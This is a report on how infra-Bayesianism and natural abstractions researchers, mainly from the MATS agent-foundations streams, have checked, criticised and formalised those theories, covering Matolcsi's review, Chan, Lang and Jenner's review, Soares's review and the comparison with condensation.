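Applicants for the stream had to answer a set of mathematical problems. MATS's application page, *Agent Foundations*, said the ideal candidate had already proved difficult original theorems, could turn a vague idea into rigorous mathematics, and could fill gaps in their knowledge from the literature. They also needed to know the theory of computation, probability theory, general topology and functional analysis. This is a high bar even for a mathematical stream; MATS's *Stream overview* for a 2026 theoretical stream on a different agenda asks for the mathematical maturity of a strong undergraduate.

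After applications closed for the second cohort, a commenter asked Kosoy how she had intended people to approach the problems. The commenter could see tedious proofs for two of them, had no method for another, and wondered what skill the problems tested. As of June 2025, nobody had replied to the comment, which was the only one on the announcement.

Kosoy held a one-hour group call each week, usually replied to messages within a day or two, and gave detailed feedback on drafts. The calls would come to about fifteen hours over three and a half months, the length of one first-cohort fellowship. Scholars must have learned most of the theory by reading, and they probably got most of Kosoy's individual attention through the feedback on drafts.

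Kosoy published a reading list in November 2023, nine days after announcing the second cohort. She also gave that cohort a lecture course, and when she released the recordings in October 2024 she apologised for the sound quality. The recordings don't cover infra-Bayesian physicalism, which contains the theory's most disputed premise.

The application page lists a single project, the learning-theoretic agenda. There is mostly no record of how Kosoy and her scholars chose particular problems within it, though some of their published work makes clear whose idea the problem was.

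MATS collected ratings of its scholars, but these are weak evidence of whether anyone had checked the mathematics. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that the average scholar scored 8.1 out of 10 on whether they should receive support to continue their research. MATS alumni gave the research plans a median grade of 76 out of 100. These figures cover every stream, and 52% of the cohort's presentations featured interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Few of the graders are likely to have known infra-Bayesianism.

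### Who stayed

It is unclear whether the stream still exists in 2026. Kosoy's list of posts up to mid-2025 contains no announcement of a later cohort, but it contains none of the first one either. She had also planned an internship in Israel, which she postponed indefinitely because of the war. An online course in learning theory was announced in January 2025, and a month later Kosoy asked who would be interested in a separate mentorship programme. Yegreg, one of the course's organisers, said there were no concrete plans to repeat the course.

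According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, fellows can apply for funded extensions of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of recent applicants got one. The extra time would help a scholar who needs most of the first three months just to learn a theory.

When Kosoy announced the second cohort, she linked to three pieces by scholars from the first. She said the most impressive work was still unpublished, and that one of those scholars, whom she did not name, now had a long-term position working on the agenda.

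Yegreg is the clearest public case of someone who took part in SERI MATS and kept working in the area. A post on quantum logic from a SERI MATS research sprint came out in February 2023, followed by *Infra-Bayesian Logic* that July and a long post in February 2024 on interpreting quantum mechanics within infra-Bayesian physicalism. The 2024 post took up a problem Kosoy had raised in 2022, when she told Filan that she had only sketched how to derive quantum mechanics in her framework.

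Yegreg's answers to readers of that post are good evidence of understanding. One reader seemed to be thinking of a simpler theory, in which the agent lists the possible worlds and plans for the worst of them. Yegreg explained that this discards the amplitudes, which quantum mechanics uses to calculate probabilities. Adding the probabilities back makes the agent's expected loss depend on how it divides reality into worlds, and an agent inside the universe has to make that division itself.

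Yegreg also separated two ideas that a newcomer might confuse. The assumption that an agent cares about computations lets it keep its values when its picture of the world changes. Infra-Bayesianism is one part of a particular way of working this out, needed because the agent is uncertain about some computations, including its own source code. Someone who can separate the two ideas can reject one and keep the other, though Yegreg has continued to work with both.

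### A logic that would not fit

Kosoy had the idea of a logic whose statements could express infra-Bayesian beliefs. Such a logic needs a semantics, a rule that assigns a mathematical object to each expression. harfe and Yegreg looked for one in category theory. A category is a collection of objects and the permitted maps between them. They tried several categories and reported in *Infra-Bayesian Logic* that none worked.

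An invented example shows one difficulty for any such semantics. Let each statement stand for a convex set of distributions, so that "A and B" stands for the distributions in both sets. Let A be the statement that a bit is 1 with probability exactly 0.3, and let B be the statement that this probability is in the range from 0.31 to 0.6. No distribution satisfies both, so "A and B" is a contradiction. It is still a contradiction if the lower end of B moves down to 0.301 or 0.3001, but when the lower end reaches 0.3, one distribution satisfies both statements. An arbitrarily small change in B can therefore make the conjunction possible, so "and" is not continuous under the usual measure of distance between sets.

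A coarser notion of closeness can permit jumps of this kind, but every neighbourhood of a set then also contains all the smaller sets inside it, so the set can't be fully separated from them. Fixing the operation this way makes it harder to build a logic that allows statements about beliefs, because that logic needs probabilities over these sets and most standard probability theory assumes that points can be separated.

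A reader who knows topology could check this kind of failure without asking Kosoy. It is a counterexample, the third kind of evidence on the scale in the first section. The result also suggests that people around the stream felt free to publish a failure.

It is much weaker evidence of independence from Kosoy's premises. She supplied the idea, and anyone searching for its semantics assumes that one is worth having. The failure of several candidates doesn't prove that no category will work, and even such a proof wouldn't settle whether an agent should represent its uncertainty with sets of distributions. Kosoy also had little at stake in any one candidate. A scholar would have shown more independence by refuting a theorem she had published or a premise she relied on.

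harfe has gone on reading Kosoy critically. Around August 2025, in a comment on one of her short posts, harfe pointed to "some subtleties" in a claim about ordinary Bayesian agents. An objection of that sort, made two years later and with no fellowship to finish, owes less to the stream's own incentives.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi came to the first cohort from pure mathematics. Towards the end of his fellowship, on 28 February 2023, he published *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*, which LessWrong lists among its posts on the theory. Kosoy had told him that only three people fully understood the original sequence. After three months studying it, Matolcsi said he was not close to a detailed understanding.

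His first doubt was whether the theory would be useful. As he understood Kosoy's argument, powerful AI systems will approximate an ideal agent, and we can prove things about the ideal that we could never learn by inspecting the system. For example, we can learn little from the neurons of AlphaZero, a chess program, but it plays roughly as a perfect search of the game would, and we can prove that a perfect search never loses to a beginner's checkmate.

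Matolcsi accepted this in principle but thought the first dangerous systems would be too far from the ideal for it to help. He compared them to Napoleon, who had goals and sometimes changed his mind when the evidence changed. Knowing how a Bayesian differs from an infra-Bayesian would not have helped a British general predict Napoleon's movements.

Kosoy defended the general approach in an interview with Will Petillo. She argued that today's algorithms may not be the ones that lead to general AI, and that the theory should cover humans too, because one might want to use it to design a system that learns human values. She also hoped to incorporate a mathematical theory of deep learning once someone found one. Matolcsi expected that such a theory, even if it succeeded, would describe something very unlike an ideal agent. Theorems about infra-Bayesian agents can't settle this disagreement, because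 it is about what future AI systems will be like.

His second complaint was that the theory had many definitions and conjectures but few results. He had looked for proven properties of infra-Bayesian agents that were false or unproved for AIXI, the best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent, and found very few. He didn't blame Kosoy, since the problems were hard and basically two people had worked on them for a few years. He said she agreed that there was no strong evidence yet that the approach would be especially fruitful. He made an exception for Newcomb's problem, which he thought the theory handled well.

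A commenter disputed even that. The theory's designers choose by hand where the Nirvana trick applies, so the commenter thought the results merely reflected their choices. Kosoy replied that a newer version of the mathematics doesn't need the trick. Her concern was learning. An ordinary reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best reward in an arbitrary repeated game of this type, while an infra-Bayesian one provably reaches it if the game is pseudocausal. She added that this was a standard for algorithms to meet, and that nobody had yet proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for the most general hypotheses she wanted to cover.

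In the same reply she argued that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. She soon corrected herself, because Marcus Ogren, her spouse, who also works on the agenda, had pointed out that she had misdescribed her own theory of physicalism. Agents following that theory would take one box in a simple repeated version of that problem.

### What the guarantees allow

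Matolcsi published a companion post the same day, with examples that anyone can recompute. He asked how much infra-Bayesian regret bounds guarantee when none of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right.

He began with an ordinary learner. On each turn it chooses X, which has a loss of 0, or Y, which has a loss of 1, and then receives an observation of 0 or 1. All its hypotheses are bandits, environments in which the probability of each observation depends only on the latest action. Its silly policy is to choose Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and to switch permanently to X once the pattern breaks.

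If the observations are fair coin flips, the pattern breaks so early that this policy chooses Y only twice on average. A bandit that produces a 1 about 27% of the time is slightly worse, with an average of 2.15 times. Matolcsi took fair coin flips to be the worst case, but this mistake doesn't change his conclusion. The policy has very low regret under every hypothesis the learner holds, and it chooses Y forever in a world that actually alternates.

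An infra-Bayesian learner can have the same fault. Suppose that each 1 now adds 10 to the learner's loss, on top of the loss from choosing Y, and that each hypothesis gives only a range for the probability of a 1. In the regret bound, an adversary, whom Kosoy and Matolcsi call Murphy, picks the worst probabilities in that range. If Murphy can't make a 1 nearly certain, he can't keep the pattern going for long. If he can, he has no reason to alternate, because alternating gives the learner a loss of 6 a turn (5 from the 1s and 1 from Y), while an unbroken run of 1s gives a loss of nearly 10. The silly policy therefore meets the regret bound in this case too.

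Richer hypotheses do rule out some failures, and Matolcsi found a case where infra-Bayesianism has an advantage. In this case, the observation is 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1) and 0 everywhere else. A classical learner whose hypotheses all have finitely many states gives this sequence such a low probability that behaving badly on it barely lowers the learner's expected performance. An infra-Bayesian learner can hold the partial hypothesis that positions divisible by 4 or 9 always show a 0 and Murphy decides the rest.

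Now suppose this learner would choose Y whenever it saw the square-free sequence. About 60.8% of positions are square-free, so if Murphy produces that sequence, the learner loses 6.08 a turn from the 1s and 1 from choosing Y, or 7.08 in total. If Murphy ignores this weakness, his best option is to put a 1 at every position he controls. That is two-thirds of them, so the learner loses 6.67 a turn. A learner that always chose X would never lose more than 6.67 a turn on average. The bad policy therefore has a regret of about 0.41 a turn, and the bound excludes it.

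We can see how fragile this protection is by changing the numbers.

| What the hypothesis fixes | Cost of each 1 | Murphy exploits the weakness | Murphy ignores it | Does the bound exclude the bad policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 at multiples of 4 and 9 | 10 | 7.08 | 6.67 | Yes |
| 0 at multiples of 4 only | 10 | 7.08 | 7.50 | No |
| 0 at multiples of 4 and 9 | 20 | 13.16 | 13.33 | No |

The first row is Matolcsi's example, and the other two are new to this report. The second row supports a worry he expressed elsewhere, that an infra-Bayesian agent might need hypotheses almost as detailed as the ones it was meant to avoid. In the third row, the learner knows just as much as in the first, and Y is just as wasteful. The bound no longer rules out the waste only because something unrelated to the learner's choice has become more expensive.

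Matolcsi made a similar point with the example of a hot stove. An agent has burned its hand on the stove enough times that it should stop. Then things go unexpectedly well elsewhere. The agent's total losses are now below the worst that its hypothesis allows, so it can burn its hand again without breaking the bound.

Kosoy conceded that the regret bound doesn't rule this out, but thought that a sensible algorithm wouldn't do it. She had in mind an algorithm that occasionally picks a hypothesis that fits the evidence and follows the best policy for it. It would touch the stove only if the best policy under some plausible hypothesis included doing so. She proposed a stricter requirement to rule the behaviour out, then wrote that it made no sense, because two hypotheses can both be true while no single policy is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that the agent may sometimes have to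 touch the stove, since a rich enough prior always contains some hypothesis under which touching it helps. Matolcsi agreed that this might be unavoidable but still found it strange.

He also qualified one of the main arguments for the theory. Kosoy's example in the first section was a learner that goes wrong about the even-numbered bits of a sequence because it can't model the odd ones. Solomonoff induction is a far more powerful predictor, which considers every computable sequence and favours those that short programs produce. Matolcsi pointed to a 2011 paper by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, who proved that Solomonoff induction learns even bits that are always 0, whatever the odd bits do. He guessed that it also learns even bits that are random, with a 20% chance of a 1, but that question was still open when he wrote. Kosoy's example is therefore right about learners with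 a few hypotheses, but it is not known to apply to Solomonoff induction, the ideal learner that infra-Bayesianism is supposed to improve on.

### Rejecting the monotonicity principle

Matolcsi's most serious objection was to the monotonicity principle in infra-Bayesian physicalism. A physicalist agent would agree to create a hell in exchange for an ice cream, because it can't count the suffering against the trade. The best answer Matolcsi had heard was that the universe is probably finite, so any region used for a hell could have been a heaven instead.

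He replied that an agent that had already created most ordinary pleasures might look for new ones, such as the joy of rescuing somebody from a torture chamber, and would not count the torture as a loss. He could imagine patches for this case, but not for every case. He therefore considered physicalism a failed framework, though one with interesting questions and ideas. In a later post he argued that ordinary infra-Bayesianism leads to the same principle under a fairly natural assumption.

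This is the fourth kind of evidence, a rejected premise, and it meets the condition set for that kind. Matolcsi could say what depended on the principle, and thought it too fundamental to remove without changing the whole framework. He quoted Kosoy's response that her counter-arguments might turn out to be completely wrong, but that working out the mathematics was a better way to find out than philosophical argument. In April 2025 Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, and its title suggests that people inside the agenda were by then trying to do without the principle.

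The stream's best evidence of independence therefore comes from Matolcsi, who advised others not to join it. He told newcomers to choose a problem and attempt their own theory first, and to read Kosoy's only when they got stuck. He regretted not spending even a few weeks on this himself. He had also met other pure mathematicians who, like him, took up infra-Bayesianism because it was the most mathematical approach available. He compared himself to a man with a hammer looking for nails. People who choose the field for this reason may be excellent at checking proofs but have no particular reason to believe the premises.

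Training under Kosoy probably made this possible. He thanked her for answering his "annoying questions" for three months, and MATS links to the review from the application page as a source of criticism. He planned to look into other approaches, although he also wrote his non-technical explainer in response to a public request from Wentworth. Kosoy's stream produced at least one person who could reject a premise for good reasons, but we don't know how many of the scholars who stayed silent could have done the same.

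### Referees from learning theory

In 2022 Kosoy told Filan that researchers in reinforcement learning theory had not studied non-realizability much. She has since brought the subject to them with two papers from 2025, listed in CSAuthors's bibliography *Vanessa Kosoy*. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, which she wrote with Appel, appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory, one of the field's main venues.

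Kosoy announced both papers on LessWrong under different names, the first as a paper on linear infra-Bayesian bandits and the second as infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory. The published titles use terms that a learning theorist would already know. A referee can judge a regret bound for a bandit without having read the 2020 sequence or caring about alignment.

An ordinary bandit resembles a row of slot machines, each with a fixed but unknown distribution of payouts. In the imprecise version, each machine has a set of distributions, and an adversary chooses from the set on every play. One of Matolcsi's examples has two actions, X and Y. After X, a bad outcome has a probability between 17% and 31%. After Y, the only constraint is that two other outcomes are equally likely, so the adversary can make the bad outcome certain. The learner should choose X, but it doesn't know these sets at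 first, and the theorems limit how much it loses while finding out. Matolcsi mentioned in his companion post that Kosoy had an unpublished paper with bounds similar to those for ordinary bandits, so scholars in the first cohort knew of this work before any referee had seen it.

Peer reviewers whom Kosoy neither chose nor trained have therefore read part of infra-Bayesianism. Their reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how closely they read the proofs. They also had no reason to bring up the hot stove, because a regret bound can be correct and interesting without guaranteeing everything we want from an AI system. Neither paper is about physicalism, and Matolcsi's objections to the monotonicity principle have had no comparable review.

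Kosoy has another link to the field as a doctoral student in the group of Shay Moran, a learning theorist at the Technion in Israel. She says her doctoral research and her alignment research are the same. As her supervisor, Moran has a stake in her success, but he can judge the work by the standards of learning theory, which predates it.

Two preprints have followed, *Ambiguous Online Learning* in June 2025 and *Stringological Sequence Prediction I* in March 2026. The second is about efficient algorithms for predicting highly repetitive sequences, and any specialist in string algorithms could check it. Matolcsi had complained that infra-Bayesianism doesn't try to deal with priors that no computer could calculate, and work on efficient prediction is at least a start on that problem.

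## Outside reviews of natural abstractions

Another critical review came out of SERI MATS the same winter as Matolcsi's. In March 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, a long account of Wentworth's work. Lang, a doctoral student in Amsterdam, worked on it as a scholar in the same cohort as Matolcsi. Chan and Jenner were doctoral students at Berkeley. Chan had also worked with Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda on an experiment relevant to Wentworth's main premise. They found that neural networks can learn different internal representations for the same task, even when they share an architecture and see the data in the same order.

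The three reviewers met Wentworth to confirm that they had understood him, and showed him a draft. They relied on him for his current views because some were unpublished. But nothing in the review suggests that he chose the project, and the reviewers argue against him in its last part.

### Nine claims

Wentworth had spread his ideas over many posts and stated most of the mathematics informally, so a careless reader could easily mistake a conjecture for a theorem. Chan and colleagues therefore began by listing his claims, and counted nine. One is a background assumption that our universe allows good summaries at all, and the other eight make up two hypotheses.

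The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. It includes four claims: most cognitive systems use the same small set of abstractions, the set is roughly discrete, any general-purpose system can learn any abstraction in it, and humans and machine-learning models are among the systems that use it.

In the redundant information hypothesis, Wentworth claims that natural abstractions are functions of information that many parts of a system repeat, and that this information can be defined precisely. In his example, any small patch of a rotating gear is enough to estimate how fast the gear rotates, but the velocity of one atom can't be worked out from a distant patch. He also claims that most information is not repeated in this way, because noise and chaos wash it out before it travels far. He told the reviewers that he was less confident in his precise definitions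 than in most of the other claims.

Separating the claims makes it easier to see which ones support which. The gear's temperature is as redundant as its speed, and so is the speed multiplied by the square root of the temperature, a quantity nobody uses. Redundancy alone can't explain why minds would settle on speed and temperature rather than a mixture of them. The explanation also needs the claim about discreteness, which Wentworth didn't mention in his own summaries of the hypothesis.

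### The Telephone theorem

Chan wrote the full proof of Wentworth's Telephone theorem. The name refers to the game in which players whisper a message along a line, each hearing only the player before. Let X0 be the message and Xt what player t hears. The information that Xt carries about the message, I(X0;Xt), can't rise along the line or go below zero, so it must level off. By the theorem, the best guess about the message also levels off, meaning that the difference between P(X0|Xt) and P(X0|Xt+1) goes to zero as t grows.

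The proof then shows that once the information levels off, the players' guesses about the message are nearly equal. At that point, player t has hardly more information than player t+k. In a chain, the difference equals I(X0;Xt|Xt+k), the amount player t could still tell someone who has already heard player t+k. This is a KL divergence, and a small KL divergence means that two distributions are close, so also hearing the earlier player barely changes a guess based on the later one. A guess based on both players is the same as a guess based on the earlier one alone, because the later player heard about the message only through the earlier one. The guesses from the two players are therefore nearly equal.

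Wentworth had already published a fairly detailed sketch, and his most precise statement of the theorem was in a comment. Chan had to specify which variables the theorem covers and in what sense the guesses converge, and control the approximations. The reviewers also stated plainly that the "summary" in the theorem is just the conditional distribution P(X0|Xt), which Wentworth had put in an appendix.

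This matters because it is easy to read too much into the theorem. It shows nothing about the summary's size, although Wentworth had cited it as showing that distant parts of a system interact through a "relatively low-dimensional summary". In an invented example, the message is two bits, and each player repeats the first bit perfectly but flips the second with probability 10%. The information about the second bit falls from 0.53 bits after one player to 0.08 after five and 0.008 after ten, so only the first bit survives in the limit. If the players instead repeat a million bits perfectly, the theorem still holds, but the summary is the whole message.

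The same example shows another way to misread the theorem. Wentworth described the surviving information as carried by "deterministic constraints", quantities that are exactly equal in neighbouring parts of the chain. In the example, anyone who hears the second bit should trust it with probability 90% after one player, 82% after two and 75.6% after three. These probabilities get closer together but are not equal at any finite distance. Wentworth had discussed this in the original post but left it out of a later summary, where many people probably learned the theorem.

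### The generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem

Lang proved the harder result. The classical theorem, which Koopman, Pitman and Darmois found separately in the 1930s, explains when one can replace a growing list of measurements with a summary of fixed size. Suppose we measure people's heights to estimate the mean μ, in units where the standard deviation is 1. If heights follow a normal distribution, the density of a height x is proportional to

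e^(μx) · e^(−x²/2) · e^(−μ²/2).

The unknown μ and the data appear together only in the product μx. Multiplying everyone's densities adds their heights in the exponent, so we can keep the number of people and the total height and discard the list of individual heights. Families of distributions with this form are called exponential families. By the classical theorem, only exponential families allow a summary of fixed size, under some regularity conditions. The Cauchy distribution, which produces far more extreme values, does not have this form, and estimating its centre requires keeping every measurement.

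Wentworth's generalisation drops the requirement that the measurements be independent. It assumes only that the joint distribution is a product of factors that each involve a few of the n variables. If D numbers, with D much smaller than n, contain all the information the variables provide about the parameters, the distribution has the exponential form except for a small number of factors.

The proof works by tracking how moving one variable changes the evidence about the parameters, measured by the log of P(X|θ)/P(X|θ₀), where θ₀ is a fixed reference value. Since the summary contains everything relevant, this log ratio depends on the data only through D numbers. We pick up to D variables whose movements can together produce every possible change in those numbers, and hold these variables and their neighbours still. Any other variable can then change the evidence only by adding multiples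 of the same D functions of θ. This gives the exponential form, except in the factors that involve the variables held still. In the normal example, every height changes the evidence through the same function, μ minus the reference value, whereas with a Cauchy distribution each height contributes a different function of the centre.

Lang's version also covers a wider class of networks than Wentworth had written down, although a few regularity conditions still needed clarifying. It is less clear how much the theorem has to do with abstractions. Wentworth had hoped to show that natural abstractions always lead to exponential families, and his 2022 research update mentioned a proof. He told the reviewers that the proof was wrong and that he now thought the statement itself had an 80% chance of being false. Someone working only from his posts could have spent months building on the claim.

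Chan and Lang supplied a proof, which is the second standard on the scale in the first section. Their proof doesn't cover Wentworth's more recent definition, under which information is redundant if it survives repeatedly redrawing each variable at random given all the others. Wentworth argued that whatever survives at a distance in the Telephone theorem must also survive this redrawing. The reviewers weren't sure this could be proved, partly because nobody had specified in what sense the process converges. They also noted that if a system contains exactly two copies of every variable, the definition makes all of its information redundant.

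### Criticisms and Wentworth's replies

Wentworth had written that the core theory was 80% nailed down. The reviewers disagreed, objecting mainly that the theorems didn't support the key claims. No theorem showed that different minds converge on the same abstractions, that abstractions are discrete, or that the summaries at a distance are small. The reviewers thought people should judge these claims by examples and experiments, and not count the theorems as significant evidence for most of them.

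Wentworth replied in the comments that he basically agreed. He said the claim about small summaries was too strong, and that he had been "a bit overexcited" when he called it basically proven. He explained that intuitions from physics had for a while led him to treat deterministic constraints as low-dimensional in practice, which was arguably not true in general. This is a substantial concession, since the claim had been one of the main reasons to find the theorem exciting.

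The reviewers also objected that the theorems were about infinite limits. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise destroys that information before it reaches another galaxy. So the abstractions that survive at infinite distance differ from the ones people use. Wentworth agreed with this too, and used it to defend his informal style. He said he hadn't yet known the right way to handle finite approximations, and thought it better to sketch a proof than to formalise it in a way he would have to discard.

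Wentworth resisted the objection that his definitions depend on how one divides a system into variables. The reviewers' example was a pair of particles whose positions are related. Suppose the positions are normally distributed with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. They then share about 1.2 bits of information. We can also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance from one particle to the other, and these two quantities share no information. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth answered that the local structure of physics strongly favours some ways of dividing up the world, and he expected that to be enough. He may be right for patches of a gear, but his theorems assume this claim about physics.

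The last gap in the theory concerned how a mind stores an abstraction. Some cryptographic functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If one AI system stores X and another stores X scrambled by such a function, the two have exactly the same information, but neither we nor the first system could read what the second had stored. Wentworth agreed that his results did not cover this and said he was working on it.

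The later work on natural latents dealt best with the objection about limits, because *Natural Latents* defines them for as few as two observables and allows for approximation. The translation theorem from the first section also replaces an informal 2023 argument about "minimal" latents, although two readers later found an error in a different proof about natural latents. The other gaps remain. The theorem takes the division into observables as given, and it guarantees that a translation exists but not that anyone can compute it. It also doesn't show that natural latents are small or common.

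The reviewers found four arguments for the agenda's relevance to alignment and thought all of them plausible to some degree. One is that alignment would be easier if AI systems shared human concepts. The reviewers agreed that it was important to know whether they do, but doubted that more theory was the way to find out. In April, September and December 2021, Wentworth was optimistic about running experiments soon, but no major test had appeared by March 2023. He had tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, and in an image-generating network. The first attempt basically didn't work, and he said the second worked quite well. He had not written up either one.

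Another argument is that we need a theory of abstraction before we can define what it means for an agent to have values. The reviewers compared this to saying that we need measure theory before we can use probability. People used probability fruitfully before measure theory made it rigorous. Wentworth also hoped that the theory would help researchers define terms such as "agency" and "modularity". The reviewers pointed out that the theory was about physical concepts, such as trees, while these terms look more mathematical. They also disagreed with his view that existing work on the insides of neural networks doesn't connect its findings to things in the real world.

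The reviewers criticised Wentworth's method for too little precision, too few experiments and too little contact with related fields. To partly address this, they compared his ideas with work in machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy. They also sketched an experiment on images of handwritten digits to test whether the smallest variable that makes the pixels independent encodes the digit and the style of writing. They admitted that the design had serious problems.

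Wentworth had argued that researchers can divide the labour, with some producing ideas and others tidying them up. The reviewers didn't object to this in principle, but the Telephone theorem and its companion had been public for about a year and a half before anyone formalised them. One reviewer later wrote that he and Wentworth hadn't seemed to disagree much in the comments. He still found Wentworth's writing about the agenda wildly more optimistic than his own view, and wished the review had made that clearer.

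### Soares's review

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a shorter review soon afterwards. He called his own review half-assed and thought the longer one was better overall. He had studied Wentworth's work the year before, so his objections are mostly independent of those in the longer review. He learned much of what he knew about the work by questioning Wentworth in person during a cross-country trip that took about 36 hours.

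Soares was sympathetic to the idea, having come to the same hope independently at MIRI. He illustrated it with a box of gas. Someone who knows only the gas's total energy can give a probability distribution for the velocity of one particle a long time from now. A much more intelligent predictor can do no better unless it can simulate the whole box, so even a superintelligence would need the concept of energy. Soares wanted to know whether something similar could be true of windows and trees.

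Soares's method was to reduce each claim to the smallest example that could refute it. Wentworth had said that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, because a market will sometimes pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose a stranger offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, then another in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, though taking both would have left each of them $2 better off. Soares replied that if Alice and Bob are capable reasoners, they will take both deals and settle up between themselves. Wentworth appeared to change his mind during the conversation, and later said that Soares's account of it had not misrepresented him in any important way.

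Soares did the same with a theorem about redundant information. He found a counterexample that repeated a single variable. Wentworth replied that the variables had to be distinct, and agreed that the theorem therefore needed infinitely many of them. Soares then constructed an infinite case in which the information in the limit differed from the limit of the finite values. Wentworth corrected a sign but accepted the point. Soares concluded that he could learn nothing about windows from the theorem, since there are only finitely many windows. He thought this problem was fatal to the theorem as it stood, but could perhaps be repaired.

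He objected that the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem assumes a short summary of the data exists, when the hard question is why the world so often allows one. Wentworth had been reasoning as though a small set of parameters guaranteed a small summary. The Cauchy distribution is a counterexample, because its centre is a single number but no short summary of the measurements keeps all the information about it. Wentworth agreed that the missing explanation was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and thanked him.

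Soares was exasperated that Wentworth made large claims in English and cited mathematics that didn't establish them. He wondered if he had misread Wentworth, who might have meant only that the results were suggestive. Wentworth, commenting on a draft, said he hadn't and supplied a quotation. Soares asked him to be more careful but remained enthusiastic on balance, because he thought good research intuitions were harder to acquire than caution about one's own results.

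Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out proofs, while Soares looked for small counterexamples. Yet all four objected to the dependence on infinite limits and the missing argument for short summaries, so neither objection was probably a misreading.

Soares raised a worry about definitions that the longer review didn't. If a natural abstraction of a window is whatever one could infer about it from all the other windows, one must already know which objects are windows. A commenter on the later post *Natural Latents: The Concepts* thought the newer theory hadn't solved this problem either.

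### Comparing natural latents with condensation

By 2025, Sam Eisenstat's condensation, a mathematical theory of concepts, offered a second theory to compare with Wentworth's. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) describes its goals and methods as similar to those of natural latents. In March 2026, Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang worked out the mathematical relationship between the two in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, written at a research residency run by PIBBSS and Iliad.

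Gillen was already familiar with both formalisms in the first section. In 2022, as a SERI MATS scholar under Wentworth, he co-wrote *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal for extracting a person's values from an AI system's model of the world. He and his co-authors took much of it from Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, and described their version as much less rigorous than hers. According to Gillen's LessWrong profile, he later worked at MIRI and then independently on how to identify the concepts a system uses. So one of Wentworth's former trainees made the comparison, but he judged Wentworth's theory against somebody else's.

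A natural latent is a single variable that several observables share. A condensation is a collection of latents, each with a label that lists the observables it contributes to. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) compares the labels to a library's card catalogue, which readers use to decide which books to fetch. A collection's score on any set of observables is the total entropy of the latents that contribute to that set, where each latent counts only for what the broader ones don't already reveal. The score can't be less than the entropy of the observables in the set. The excess measures how much irrelevant material one has to fetch, and in a perfect condensation it is zero for every set.

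Gillen and Chiang illustrate this with 36 points in a plane, grouped into four clusters that form two larger groups. A model that generates all the points from one block of noise scores well only on the full set, because getting even a single point requires the entire block. A model with separate latents for the groups, the clusters and the individual points scores well on most sets.

They show how to turn any natural latent into a condensation by attaching it to all the observables and also giving each observable its own latent, which is a copy of that observable. We can try this on the coin from the first section, with two batches of a thousand flips, where Λ is the majority outcome of the first batch.

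| Observables fetched | Excess in the condensation score | The same quantity as an error of the natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| First batch | 0 | H(Λ∣X1), redundancy |
| Second batch | 0.058 bits | H(Λ∣X2), redundancy |
| Both batches | 2.9 bits | I(X1;X2∣Λ), mediation |

The majority outcome is both a poor natural latent and a poor condensation, with the same numerical errors in each case. For approximate latents in general, the excess is at most the sum of the two kinds of error, so a natural latent with error ε gives a condensation with error at most 2ε.

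In the other direction, one can start with a good condensation and bundle together every latent that contributes to more than one observable. The bundle mediates, but in general it meets only the weaker redundancy condition, that it can be recovered when any single observable is missing. It meets the stronger condition, that each observable alone reveals it, only if nothing is shared among just some of the observables. In the example of the 36 points, the clusters are shared among only some of the observables, so no single natural latent of the stronger kind describes all the data.

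Both theories also have theorems on when agents will agree. If two agents have perfect condensations of the same observables, each latent in one is a function of the matching latent in the other and the broader latents above it. When there is only one shared latent, it has no latents above it, so the result reduces to the agreement theorem for exact natural latents.

Someone reviewing a single theory can check that its theorems follow from its definitions, but has little basis for judging the definitions. Comparing two theories gives some evidence about them. Wentworth and Eisenstat started from different requirements, and the calculations show that they ended up measuring some of the same quantities, which would be surprising if either definition were arbitrary. The comparison also shows what each of the two redundancy conditions commits a researcher to. A definition must be fairly exact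 before anyone can derive another from it, so the derivation might have failed with Wentworth's 2023 version. The proofs are short calculations with entropies that a student of information theory could check.

Agreement between natural abstractions and condensation, Eisenstat's theory, is not evidence for the assumptions they share. Both measure information without accounting for how hard it is to extract, and both take the division into observables as given, so the reviewers' 2023 objections also apply to condensation. The two projects are also not entirely separate, since Shallow Review lists condensation among the outputs of the natural abstractions agenda.

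In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat asks for less artificial examples and says that his definition of an almost perfect condensation contains many somewhat arbitrary choices. Another difficulty arises in a scene containing a tree and its branches. If the branches are nearly as large as the tree, one can't estimate the tree's shape without looking at them, and the current theorems no longer separate the two concepts cleanly.

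### What a review costs

None of these reviewers published how many hours they spent. One of the three people who wrote the 2023 review described it as very high effort. Soares spent much of a 36-hour journey on his questions and had further exchanges online, but gave up on a full account after his draft had sat unfinished for about a year. A thorough review therefore probably takes weeks of work, even for people who know the right mathematics.

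Others have criticised the agenda's premises, which they could do without checking its proofs. Before the 2023 review came out, Charlie Steiner had questioned whether natural abstractions would be few enough to be useful, and Steve Byrnes had argued that they weren't the main obstacle in alignment. A fellow in a later agent foundations programme wrote *Abstractions are not Natural*, about whether different minds would converge on the same abstractions at all.

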